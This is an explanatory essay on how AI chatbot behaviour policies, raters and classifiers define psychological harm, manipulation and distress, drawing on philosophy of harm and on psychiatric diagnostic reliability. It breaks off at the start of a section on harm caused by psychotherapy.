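# How AI behaviour policies handle psychological harm, manipulation and distress

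## How a harm word travels from a policy to a model's answer

Companies that build AI chatbots write behaviour policies, which are rules for the language model that produces the replies and for the people and businesses that use it. Many of these policies forbid or limit psychological harm, manipulation, emotional distress and unhealthy reliance on the chatbot. Clinicians, courts, philosophers and users disagree about what those words cover, so writing "avoid psychological harm" into a policy does little to define the term. Much of the meaning comes later, from contractors who label examples, engineers who choose cut-off scores and, quite often, other AI models.

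### The documents and who reads them

A model spec is a behaviour policy addressed to the model, which the developer uses to train and evaluate it. Some developers call theirs a constitution. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its first version in 2024. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes and uses the text. Although the spec is addressed to the model, OpenAI names humans as the primary audience: its own employees, users, outside developers, researchers and policymakers, who need something concrete to debate. The text also sets a target for the models, usually up to three months ahead of their actual behaviour.

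A usage policy tells users and business customers what they may do with a model, and the developer enforces it with warnings, limits and bans. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a Safeguards team both designs and enforces the policy, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises businesses that build products on Claude to make sure their customers understand the permitted uses, and to warn, slow down or suspend repeat violators. How such a business interprets the policy can therefore also affect what its customers are allowed to do.

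A refusal rule is an instruction about when the model should decline, answer in part or redirect. It may be a single line in a model spec. OpenAI separates hard rules, which no user or business can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb. The policy against abuse is a default, so a user who asks for a roast should generally get one.

The last item, a classifier, is a program that scores a message or conversation for a category of harm and triggers an action if the score is above a set level. Users never see it and usually never learn that it ran. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, some specially trained and others only given a written prompt. It can run several at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of violation.

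### Four conversations

Four invented cases show what these documents have to deal with.

- (A) A novelist asks a chatbot for a blunt verdict on a manuscript. The verdict is blunt, and it devastates the novelist.
- (B) An adult uses a companion app, in which the model plays a friend or partner. When the user says goodnight, the character replies that it will be lonely.
- (C) A user wants help with a letter to a brother who is addicted to drugs. The letter should use guilt to get the brother into rehab.
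- (D) A user who has hardly slept for days believes that a television presenter is sending them messages, and asks the model to confirm it.

Nobody in these conversations makes a threat or asks for anything obviously illegal. Whether any of the conversations involves psychological harm depends on what that phrase means, and several different people decide its meaning.

### From the policy text to the reply

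A harm word first appears in the policy text. Anthropic's harm framework has five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. The company uses the framework to think about the likelihood and scale of misuse, and says explicitly that it is not a formal grading system. "Psychological" is therefore a heading at this stage, and policy staff decide what belongs under it. Outside specialists, including some in mental health, help them by testing the models with difficult prompts to find weak points. At OpenAI, any employee may propose wording for the model spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text.

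Raters, who may be people or models, need more than a heading to decide whether conversation (A) is a violation. They need a guideline, ideally with an operational definition, which states which observations count as an instance so that two people can check the same case. Some guidelines come close to this. Experts do much of the defining in a system like *FlexGuard* (2026), which scores the risk in chatbot conversations. They designed rubrics with seven categories of harm and five tiers of severity. A language model then applied the rubrics to user messages and recommended a normal answer, an answer with added safety advice, a redirection or a refusal.

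In other cases, the vague words reach the model unchanged. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a study that traces unsafe behaviour in models back to their training data, includes a guideline with a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. Level 3 covers "moderately harmful content that may offend or disturb", without specifying who would be disturbed or how much. Qwen 3 8B, a small language model, used this guideline to score every document in the training set. For borderline documents, it had to rely on what it had already learned about the word "disturb". The guideline's worked example, in which a call to overthrow a corrupt government scores 4 for "illegal activity", is of little help in scoring a document involving a weeping novelist.

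The raters' verdicts become labelled examples, and at this stage a vote can decide what a label means. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a set of safety classifiers for Polish, counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of annotators had put it there. Of roughly 6,900 texts, 796 counted as self-harm. The paper explicitly treats safety as a matter of social consensus, not objective truth. Its other unsafe categories are hate, sex, vulgarity and crime. There is no separate category for psychological harm, so conversations (B) and (C) would probably be labelled safe. A phrase that matters a great deal in a policy can drop out at this stage because the labelling scheme has no category for it.

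Developers can train the chat model itself without human labels. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic proposed, they write a list of principles and a model does most of the remaining work. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A model drafts a reply to a risky request. A separate copy criticises the draft against one randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises it. After several rounds, the developer trains a new model on the revisions. In a second phase, a model compares pairs of replies and chooses the one that better fits a random principle, and the developer uses these choices in further training.

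The critic and the judge both have to interpret the principle, and the method does not check how they do it. He and colleagues give the example of "minimize harm", which a model could unpredictably apply to physical harm alone in some cases and to emotional and reputational harm as well in others. A critic that read the principle narrowly would leave the verdict in (A) unchanged, while one that read it broadly might soften the verdict. The new model would learn from whichever revision resulted. Courts face the same problem with statutes, but they have precedents, appeals and records of what legislators intended. He and colleagues find no comparable safeguards in model training.

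For a classifier, the definition may shrink to one question. The builders of *Shieldstral* (2026) give their model an instruction about context and strictness, a document, and a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model produces a raw score for each answer, and the safety score *s* comes from the two:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

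The program classes the document as a "yes" when *s* is above 0.5. If the raw score for "yes" is 1 higher than for "no", *s* is about 0.73, and if it is 1 lower, *s* is about 0.27. *s* measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes", not how bad the harm is, so a mild insult can score higher than a subtle cruelty. The score also depends heavily on how the question is worded. "Does this reply cause distress?" and "Does this reply try to cause distress?" should give quite different scores for (A).

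Somebody also has to choose the cut-off score, which is a policy decision even though it looks like an engineering setting. *GuardPaint* (2026), which screens AI-generated images, compared scores with human judgment on a set of hard cases and put the cut-off where it reflected the moderation policy its builders wanted.

When a classifier fires, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that steers the model's replies, or in a narrow set of cases stop the reply. Repeated violations can lead to a warning or a closed account. If the model carefully changes the subject, the user in (D) cannot tell whether that came from a policy writer, a rater, a training run or a threshold. The policy writers may not have wanted that reply. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully match its model spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because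 models can generalise in ways the company did not intend.

### Why careful readers still disagree

People who read the same clause and reach different verdicts may be disagreeing about quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

Vagueness is the most familiar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a word as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. An hour of gloom after a bad review is not psychological harm, but a year of being unable to work very plausibly is. The novelist in (A) passes from one to the other at some point, but nobody can say exactly when, even with more facts about the novelist. The Encyclopedia's *Law and Language* makes the same point about car tyres, which go bald even though losing one molecule of rubber never turns a good tyre into a bald one. Lawmakers deal with this by setting a minimum tread depth. A policy writer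 could likewise set a number of days, though the line would be partly arbitrary.

A clause is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. A clause against "manipulative output", for example, could cover only output that manipulates the user, or it could also cover text that the user will send to manipulate somebody else. On the narrower reading, the clause does not cover the letter in (C), because the model is not manipulating the user. The drafter can fix this by adding a few words, which is a reason to keep ambiguity separate from vagueness, though usage is loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) notes that "ambiguous" can itself mean either "uncertain" or "having several meanings", and He et al. use it for rules that are vague, underspecified or inconsistent.

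Suppose the drafter adds the words, so that the clause plainly covers letters to third parties. Two people may still disagree about (C). One thinks a family is entitled to make an addict feel what the addiction has done to them, while the other thinks that using a man's guilt to influence him bypasses his judgment, whatever the purpose. They can agree about every fact and about what the letter will say. Manipulation is a contested concept for them because their different values lead them to dispute its proper use.

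The idea comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. His *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) opens with two remarks about a painting. People who argue over whether it is "painted in oils" agree on what the words mean and can check, whereas people who argue over whether it is "a work of art" disagree about how the term should be used. Gallie's main example is an imaginary sport, a little like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the champions are whoever plays best. One team's supporters prize speed, others prize direction or swerve, and every group calls its own team the true champions. Gallie held that such disputes can be genuine, with respectable arguments and evidence on each side, even though no argument will end them.

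He required that the concept be used to appraise a valued achievement that is complex, open to change as circumstances change, and made up of parts that people can rank differently. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept and have some grasp of their criteria. Harm fails the first condition as written, since it is hardly an achievement. It fits by extension, because people who dispute what counts as psychological harm are often disputing what makes a mental life good or a choice free, and people value both.

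Gallie also considered the objection that the rival supporters are merely confused and use one word for several different aims. He answered that they share an exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose play they all accept as the way to play the game. Looking for a shared example also helps with policy words. If both parties to the dispute over (C) agree that a swindler who fakes a family emergency is manipulating his victim, they probably have one concept and disagree about what else it covers. If they share no clear case, it may be better to replace the word with two. The categories overlap, and Gallie noted that a contested concept is also liable to be ambiguous at first and persistently vague.

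### Cases nobody foresaw

Conversation (B) is also difficult because a rule against emotional manipulation draws on centuries of experience with people manipulating other people, and a software character that claims to be lonely at bedtime is new. The claim might be a lie, part of a story the user chose, or a way to keep the user in the app.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this kind of problem in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, while bicycles and roller skates are doubtful cases. A child's electric toy car raises a question the rule-makers never considered. They had decided that quiet in the park justified excluding cars and buses, but not whether it mattered more than a child's fun. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. He said it arises because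 rule-makers can't know every case that will come up, and so their aim is not yet fully determinate. Whoever decides the new case makes a choice, and that choice makes the aim more definite. Under an AI behaviour policy, the choice may fall to a rater with a guideline or to a model.

Open texture is easy to confuse with vagueness. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) distinguishes them, drawing on Friedrich Waismann, the philosopher who introduced the idea of open texture. Vagueness involves borderline cases that a drafter can foresee, such as whether dusk counts as darkness. Open texture is the potential of even a precise word to become vague when something unexpected appears, and no amount of precision removes that potential. Schauer also distinguishes both from cases where the wording is clear but the result looks wrong. The legal theorist Lon Fuller asked whether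 Hart's rule would keep out a military truck that some patriots wanted to mount in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, so the problem is the rule, not the word. Similarly, in conversation (A), a ban on replies that severely distress the user clearly covers the reply that devastated the novelist, even though the novelist had asked for exactly that.

Replacing definitions with examples does not solve the problem. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to guess whether it matters which hand his father used, how fast he moved or where he put the hat. A spoken rule identifies the relevant feature, but it too can leave an unfamiliar case unsettled. AI developers use both rules and examples. OpenAI adds short pairs of good and bad replies to its rules, often for a hard request close to a boundary. *Can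 Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares the two methods by giving moderation models either a written policy or labelled precedents, with ten precedents for each category in one version. On Hart's account, neither method would settle (B) unless somebody had already thought about companion apps.

### Acts, effects and purposes

A drafter who cannot define "psychological harm" precisely can still choose whether a clause tests conduct, effect or intent. A conduct test forbids listed acts, whatever their result. An effect test forbids anything that causes, or is likely to cause, a stated result. An intent test forbids acts done for a stated purpose.

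A conduct clause might bar the model from insulting users, claiming to be lonely when a user leaves, writing text that plays on guilt, or confirming a user's belief that strangers are sending them hidden messages. An effect clause might bar replies likely to cause serious distress or worsen someone's mental state. An intent clause might bar replies that serve the purpose of hurting or exploiting someone.

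| Conversation | Conduct clause | Effect clause | Intent clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Blunt verdict | Allowed, if harsh without insult | Forbidden, if devastation was likely | Allowed |
| (B) Lonely companion | Forbidden | Probably allowed for a single goodnight | Depends on why the developer designed the character this way |
| (C) Guilt letter | Forbidden | Depends on whether the brother's pain now or his health later counts | Allowed, since the user wants to help |
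| (D) Presenter's messages | Forbidden to confirm | Forbidden to confirm | Allowed, since nobody wants to do harm |

(D) is the only case that the conduct and effect clauses both clearly cover, but the intent clause excludes it. This is a reason to be wary of defining psychological harm by bad motives.

The tests also need different evidence. The novelist's devastation comes after the reply, so a model applying the effect clause has to predict it. OpenAI points out that the model can rely only on what it can observe in the conversation, and rarely knows the user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer. Intent is hard for raters to judge too. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how well models apply moderation rules to posts with pictures, left out cases that depended on intent, identity or user history that the evidence did not support. Excluding such cases is a sensible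 way to get reliable labels, but the resulting test shows little about how well models apply an intent clause.

A conduct clause is the easiest to check, because two raters can both see whether the character claimed to be lonely. But it misses anything it doesn't list, including circumstances that excuse an act. Hart thought that rules against specific acts work well where very few circumstances change our view of the act, as with killing. Circumstances change our view of playing on guilt much more often. The letter in (C) might come from someone who has already sat through two overdoses, or from someone who wants the brother out of a shared flat, and a model following the conduct clause would refuse both.

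## When distress counts as harm

A policy clause that forbids an effect has to name that effect. Most philosophers who write about harm define it as an event making someone's life go worse, which can happen to a person who feels fine, though they disagree about what to compare that life with. Distress is a different standard, and it seems an obvious one for a chatbot because users report it and raters can usually picture it.

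*The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* (Fritzsche and Unruh, 2026) separates the question of when a person suffers harm, which is about well-being, from the question of when somebody harms another person, which is about responsibility. A behaviour policy eventually needs to answer both, but judging whether a reply harmed the novelist in conversation (A) requires some idea of what suffering harm is.

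### Worse off than what?

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. In Fritzsche and Unruh's example, Ana punches Bob and his eye swells up. The punch harms him because his eye would otherwise have been fine. But if Celia would have thrown an identical punch had Ana not, Bob's eye would have swollen either way. The account then implies that Ana does him no harm, which is very hard to believe.

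The account can also imply harm where there seems to be none. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg imagine that Batman owns two sets of golf clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse one. Otherwise he would have given Robin the better set, so the gift counts as a harm. A chatbot's decent answer would also count as a harm if the model would otherwise have produced an excellent one.

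Adam Wingårdh makes a more general objection in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). Wingårdh argues that in most standard cases of harm, there is no truth about whether the victim would have been better off otherwise. Chatbots are a fairly concrete example, because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so there may be no particular reply that the novelist would have received instead.

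A temporal account avoids the problem by saying that you suffer harm if you are worse off than you were before. Johansson and Risberg show that this account misses an obvious harm. In their example, a boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He stays exactly as ill as he was, so on the temporal account she has not harmed him.

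Non-comparative accounts drop the comparison and treat harm as being in a bad state. Bob's eye hurts, so he is in a bad state. But people who start out very well off can lose a lot without ending up in a bad state. In *Harm* (2015), Rabenberg discusses a genius whose brain injury leaves them with average intelligence. Average intelligence isn't a bad state, but the genius has clearly suffered harm. Rabenberg also imagines a sorcerer who replaces somebody's torn-off arm with a mediocre one that hurts when raised. The sorcerer has caused a bad state of a sort, but it would be strange to say that the sorcerer harmed the patient.

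The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that harm involves being in a state that clashes severely with one's will. Rabenberg objects that a child whose parent orders her out of the mud may well be in such a state, even though she has suffered no harm.

These cases are artificial, but conversations (A) and (D) have the same structures. We can give each person an invented well-being score out of 10, where anything under 5 is a bad state. The blunt verdict lowers the novelist from 8 to 6, but a literary agent was about to give the same verdict, so the novelist would have dropped to 6 anyway. The sleepless user in (D) starts at 3 and stays there after the model agrees that the television presenter is sending messages. If the model hadn't agreed, the user would have phoned a sister, slept and recovered to 6.

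| Conversation | Before | After the reply | Without the reply | Counterfactual | Temporal | Non-comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Blunt verdict | 8 | 6 | 6 | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| (D) Delusion confirmed | 3 | 3 | 6 | Harm | No harm | Harm |

The temporal verdict is the opposite of the other two in both conversations. The counterfactual verdict can also change with small details of the story. Without the agent, the verdict on (A) becomes "harm". If the user in (D) would have kept the belief whatever the model said, which is quite plausible for a delusion, the verdict becomes "no harm", even though the model has just endorsed a psychotic belief. The non-comparative verdict on (D) would still be "harm", but it doesn't show that the reply caused the harm, because the user was already in a bad state before the model replied.

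The period matters too. A novelist who is at 6 tonight may be at 9 next year with a much better book.

### Interests, hurt feelings and wrongs

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, based his account of harm on a person's interests. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he says you have an interest in something when you stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Someone harms you by thwarting that interest. Welfare interests are in things you need whatever your goals are, such as health and enough money, and you have some of these interests even if you do not want the thing in question. Ulterior interests are in stable, long-range goals, such as producing a book.

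Wanting something does not by itself give a person a stake in it. A football fan may desperately want the team to win, but has no stake in the result unless they have bet on it. Feinberg concluded that people are often disappointed or frustrated without being harmed.

This gives fairly clear results for both conversations. An accurate verdict may well advance the novelist's interest in producing a good book, while a careless one that led the novelist to throw away a good manuscript would set it back. The user in (D) has a welfare interest in health, so a confirmation that prolongs the illness sets that interest back even if the user is grateful for it. But Feinberg thought only human beings could invade an interest, in the usual legal sense, while nature or bad luck could merely block one. For a chatbot, the invader would presumably have to be the developer or someone else who deployed it.

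Accounts in Feinberg's tradition often add that the setback must be wrongful. Cohen (2018) defends such a definition in *Harm* and applies it to universities. Cohen argues that taking part in open discussion of offensive material is never wrongful, and so never harmful, although some people may feel hurt. This argument depends almost entirely on the claim that such discussion is never wrongful, so it gives someone who thinks a particular discussion did wrong a student no reason to change their mind. A similar argument would give no reason to someone who thinks the model should have been gentler with the novelist.

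Policies tend to conflate several of these notions. Distress is a bad feeling, whatever caused it. Hurt, in the everyday emotional sense, is distress at how somebody has treated or judged you. Feinberg used "offence" as a technical term for disliked mental states, such as disgust, shame and anxiety, that result from someone else's wrongful conduct. According to Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense*, he thought the criminal law could sometimes address serious offence, but only with punishments similar to a parking ticket. Harm is a loss of well-being or a setback to interests, depending on the account.

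A person can be wronged without any obvious harm. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* quotes Feinberg's definition, under which one person wrongs another when their indefensible conduct violates the other's right. A drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian has wronged the pedestrian, even if the pedestrian never finds out. Manipulating someone into a choice that happens to suit them may be a wrong of the same kind.

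### Harm without distress, and distress without harm

Suppose a chatbot convinces a retired engineer that his theory of gravity is a historic breakthrough. He is happier than he has been for years, and he is spending his savings on publishing it. On Feinberg's account, his interests are set back from the first payment, long before he feels any distress. Rabenberg's genius might also feel no distress, if the injury lowered their ambitions as well as their intelligence, so that being average no longer bothered them. Rabenberg still counts this as harm, and I expect most people would agree.

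Whether the delusion harmed the engineer depends on what well-being is. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter can call it harmful only if it makes him miserable later or deprives him of happiness he would otherwise have had. If he dies delighted before the money runs out, they may have to conclude that it did him no harm. Definitions of harm cannot settle this, because philosophers usually try to keep them neutral between theories of well-being.

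Distress without harm is more familiar. A widow who asks a chatbot for help with a eulogy may cry over every draft, but the harm came from the death, and a model that steered her away from the subject would hardly help her. In an example from Feinberg, a witness who sees a hit-and-run driver knock down a stranger may be very unhappy, but the witness's own interests are largely unaffected. In exposure therapy, a patient with a fear of spiders spends time near spiders, and some fear is an expected part of the treatment.

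One could reasonably object that fear and grief are bad for people while they last. Johansson and Risberg treat intense pain as a clear example of something harmful in itself. They also distinguish harm in one respect from harm overall. A painful operation that improves the patient's life for years is harmful in one respect but beneficial overall, and the same can be true of exposure therapy and good criticism. So distress may always be a harm in one respect, but distress alone does not make something harmful overall. If a policy's only instruction is "avoid psychological harm", it is unclear which kind of harm it forbids. If it forbids anything harmful in one respect, a model could not help a therapist plan an exposure therapy session.

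### Whether to give up on the concept

The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in 2012 that ethical theorists should stop using the concept of harm. He listed what a good account of harm should do, including fitting clear cases, explaining what all harms have in common and not assuming that harming is wrong, and argued that no existing account met all these requirements. He called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and suspected that people are quicker to call an act harmful when they already think it is wrong.

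Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of existing accounts does not show that the concept is a jumble. They add that if moral disapproval distorts judgments about harm, defenders of a simple account can dismiss some counterexamples as products of that distortion. They propose that an event harms someone if it adversely affects their well-being. Ana's punch does so whatever Celia was planning, and Batman's gift does not. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, instead combines two of the older accounts, defining harm as either a loss of well-being or the presence of ill-being. With the invented scores above, both the novelist and the sleepless user would suffer harm on this account. Folland (2025), in *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*, examines several arguments for scepticism, including the claim that harm is morally insignificant, and finds none of them convincing.

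These replies may well save the concept of harm for ethical theory, but they are less useful to a rater, because deciding whether a response "adversely affected" the novelist's well-being is about as difficult as deciding whether it was harmful. Johansson and Risberg accept that their account is in some sense less informative than its rivals. Bradley's advice to name the thing you want to prevent, where possible, seems better as a drafting rule than as a conclusion about ethics.

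Fritzsche and Unruh use a hypothetical case to show what can go wrong when people don't say which concept of harm they are using. A stroke has left a man permanently impaired and unable to make decisions, and doctors must decide whether to continue life support. The neurologist compares his condition with death and sees no harm in continuing. The man's partner compares it with his life before the stroke, while the ethicist considers the condition in itself. They could argue for hours without noticing that they mean different things by "harm". Fritzsche and Unruh do not favour any of the three concepts. They recommend that people state which one they are using, which a policy could do in a sentence.

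### Concept creep

Even a shared understanding of harm may change over time. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam used the term "concept creep" for the gradual expansion of concepts such as abuse, bullying and trauma. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of cases, and vertical creep extends it to milder cases. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* (Kitsik, 2025) summarises some of Haslam's examples. "Abuse" came to include emotional abuse and neglect as well as physical and sexual abuse. "Bullying" came to cover behaviour in workplaces as well as schools, stopped requiring intent and began to depend on how the victim perceived events.

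Researchers have tested the thesis on large collections of historical texts, and the evidence is stronger for horizontal creep than for vertical creep. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reviews studies in which concepts such as addiction, bullying and trauma broadened within academic psychology. Researchers studying vertical creep looked for words appearing in less emotionally intense contexts over time, and their findings for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma were mixed. This research therefore does not prove that people now call every minor upset a trauma.

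The varied use of "trauma" is still a useful warning for anyone defining harm by distress. The diagnostic definition of a traumatic event shifted from the event's objective severity towards the distress it caused, according to the University of Melbourne's *What is trauma?*, which comes from Haslam's research group. The word can also mean either the event or its psychological impact. *Does the Wide Reach of the "Trauma-informed" Model Exceed its Narrow Grasp?* separates a narrow clinical concept, with a criterion for which events qualify, from a broad moral and political one. A rater using the broad concept could label (A) quite differently from one using the narrow concept.

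Broadening the definition of harm may be justified. Haslam told the New Statesman (2022) that sensitive definitions identify distress and misbehaviour that people used to tolerate, "and that's a good thing". Critics worry that a broader definition of trauma would medicalise minor events and make people less resilient. *A new paradigm for defining trauma* responds that clinicians can regard the symptoms as the nervous system's adaptive response to overwhelming threat, not as pathology, but acknowledges that this view needs more research. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes a hypothesis that greater awareness may improve detection and reduce stigma, but that interpreting an ordinary bad experience as a sign of illness may also make it more distressing. If so, a chatbot that treats every sad message as evidence of psychological harm could add to users' distress.

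Text corpora can show that a term's usage has changed, but not whether the newly included cases are real injuries. Kitsik argues that much of the dispute is about which problems deserve attention and money. People can still tell street harassment from workplace harassment when one term covers both, just as Spanish speakers can tell fingers from toes although *dedos* covers both. But if a university has publicly committed to dealing with "sexual harassment", widening the term puts pressure on it to deal with more cases. A developer that promises to prevent "psychological harm" makes a similar commitment, which can grow without anyone editing the policy.

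### What a clause can target

A drafter could write a rule about how the user feels, such as "do not cause serious distress". Raters can check this against what users write, and severe distress matters even if it has no further consequences. But the rule forbids the verdict in (A), and it permits the confirmation in (D) if the user finds it comforting. An exception for distress that the user has knowingly asked for would solve the problem in the novelist's case but not in the engineer's, because the engineer is happy.

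A clause about lasting setbacks to health, finances or relationships would cover the engineer and probably (D), while still allowing blunt criticism. Clinicians' measures of duration and lost functioning could help make it precise. The drafter would also have to choose a baseline for comparison, which could be the probable outcome of a competent, honest reply. With that baseline, confirming a delusion could count as harm even if another chatbot would have confirmed it anyway, and a decent answer would not count as harmful merely because a brilliant one was possible. Because this is still an effect clause, the model has to predict the outcome.

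The third possibility is to forbid a wrong, such as telling a user who shows signs of psychosis that a delusion is true. This is a conduct clause, so raters could check it from the transcript, and it would apply even if the user soon recovered. The novelist would have no grounds to complain about an honest verdict delivered without contempt. But the drafter has to decide what users are entitled to from a chatbot, and people who disagree about the guilt letter in (C) are likely to disagree about that too.

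## How clinicians define and grade psychological harm

Clinicians regularly have to decide whether someone's distress is serious enough to treat, and sometimes whether treatment has made a patient worse. Psychiatry has a threshold between mental disorder and ordinary unhappiness for the first decision, and psychotherapy researchers have developed checklists of the bad effects of therapy for the second. A policy writer could borrow from both, but the checklists are probably the better model for judging a chatbot's reply, because whoever fills one in has to say what caused the problem, which a diagnosis usually leaves open.

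### Where a disorder begins

Most diagnoses in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, require a list of symptoms and a further criterion, usually that the symptoms cause "clinically significant distress or impairment" in the person's social life, work or another important part of life. *A close look at sociality in DSM criteria* found this usual form of the criterion in 103 of the manual's 192 categories, and some version of it in 163. The current edition, DSM-5-TR, keeps the criterion. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 similarly describes mental disorders as disturbances that usually go with distress or impairment in personal, family, social or working life.

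The criterion exists because many symptoms are common among healthy people. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, which discusses the previous editions of both manuals, explains that the criterion sets the threshold when symptoms, particularly mild ones, are not pathological in themselves. Either distress or impairment is enough, so a person who feels terrible but gets to work every day can qualify, as can someone who feels fine but has stopped going to work.

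Critics have called the DSM-5's general definition of mental disorder circular. *Causality in Psychiatry* objects that it explains a mental disorder by a disturbance in mental functioning. The phrase "clinically significant" has a similar weakness. If it means "serious enough for a clinician to treat", it doesn't help a clinician decide whether to treat.

A definition of mental disorder based on distress or disability can also include too much or too little. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* gives the examples of bereavement and exam stress, which can both be very distressing without being disorders. In primary care, some patients below the diagnostic threshold are as distressed and disabled as patients above it. A person with schizophrenia may hear God giving commands and still function well, without any distress. Estimates of how many people have a mental disorder vary several-fold depending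 on whether researchers include mild cases.

The DSM excludes expected and culturally approved responses to a common stressor or loss, such as grief, from its definition of mental disorder. This helps, but someone still has to judge how much despair to expect in a given case, such as when a novelist's book is rejected.

The DSM-5's general definition links disorder to distress only loosely, describing disorders as "usually" associated with significant distress or impairment. *What is a mental disorder?* recounts that Stein and colleagues had proposed treating distress or disability as a consequence of every disorder, but it accepts that "usually" may be technically accurate because of rare exceptions.

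The philosopher and clinician Jerome Wakefield proposed a stricter test, "harmful dysfunction". An internal mechanism must fail to perform the function it evolved to perform, and the failure must be harmful. A reading disorder meets the first condition, but illiteracy does not, because an illiterate person may lack only schooling. The second condition is a value judgement. Wakefield's definition of disorder is therefore awkward for a policy writer who turns to psychiatry to define psychological harm, because it already relies on the idea of harm.

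Philosophers Singh and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that no single definition of mental disorder can serve every clinical, ethical and legal purpose, according to the review *Definitions of "Mental Disorder" from DSM-III to DSM-5*. A court that requires a "medically recognised" condition therefore relies on a definition that psychiatrists wrote for other purposes.

### How far trained clinicians agree

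Before publishing the DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested how consistently clinicians applied the draft criteria. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes how 279 clinicians assessed 2,246 patients at 11 hospitals and clinics. More than 86% of the patients had two interviews, with different clinicians, between four hours and two weeks apart. The gap was long enough to keep the two judgements independent but short enough that few patients would recover or fall ill in between. The clinicians did not know the patients' earlier diagnoses. They interviewed in their usual way and then completed a computer checklist of symptoms.

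The trials measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of patients on whom the clinicians agreed and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is full agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives these results for adults:

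| Diagnosis | Sites | Kappa | 95% interval | The trials' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | Very good |
| Major depressive disorder | 4 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | 2 | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | Unacceptable |

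Figures from the Houston site show roughly what kappa means in practice. Clinicians there diagnosed major depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. If two clinicians make the diagnosis equally often and one has diagnosed a patient with depression, the chance that the other does too is 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64, or about 52%. For PTSD at the same site, the chance is about 82%.

The criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition, so new wording does not explain the low figure. The trial team's main explanation is that most patients had several problems at once. One clinician might record depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, while another might decide that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They would agree only on PTSD. Agreement also varied by site, with kappa for depression ranging from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at UCLA.

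Everyone in the trials was already a patient with symptoms, so the clinicians were mostly deciding what to call a problem, not whether there was one. The results therefore don't show that clinicians cannot recognise suffering. They also provide little evidence about the boundary between a bad week and an illness, which is the one that matters most to a chatbot policy.

Critics thought the association was accepting too little agreement. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter to a psychiatric journal written before the results appeared, pointed out that a study of children's skin lesions had called kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". The trial team replied in effect that ordinary interviews with unselected patients were bound to produce lower agreement than earlier trials, which had used carefully chosen patients and highly trained interviewers.

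Giving interviewers a script seems to make diagnoses more consistent. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* tested a structured interview on 60 people and found kappas of 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety, but only 0.29 for social anxiety. Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020) later corrected errors in the text of the results, but the kappas for depression and generalised anxiety match the published counts. The sample was small, and the interviews covered disorders at any point in a person's life.

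A script can make people's judgments consistent without making them correct. The field-trial report gives the example of fever, which two doctors can measure reliably although it does not identify a single disease. Similarly, a policy clause such as "Flag any message containing the word 'hopeless'" would produce almost perfect agreement but many bad decisions.

### Harm caused by treatment

A diagnosis describes a person's condition, regardless of its cause. Researchers who study harm from psychotherapy need to know whether the therapy caused the condition, and they distinguish several things that people tend to call "harm".

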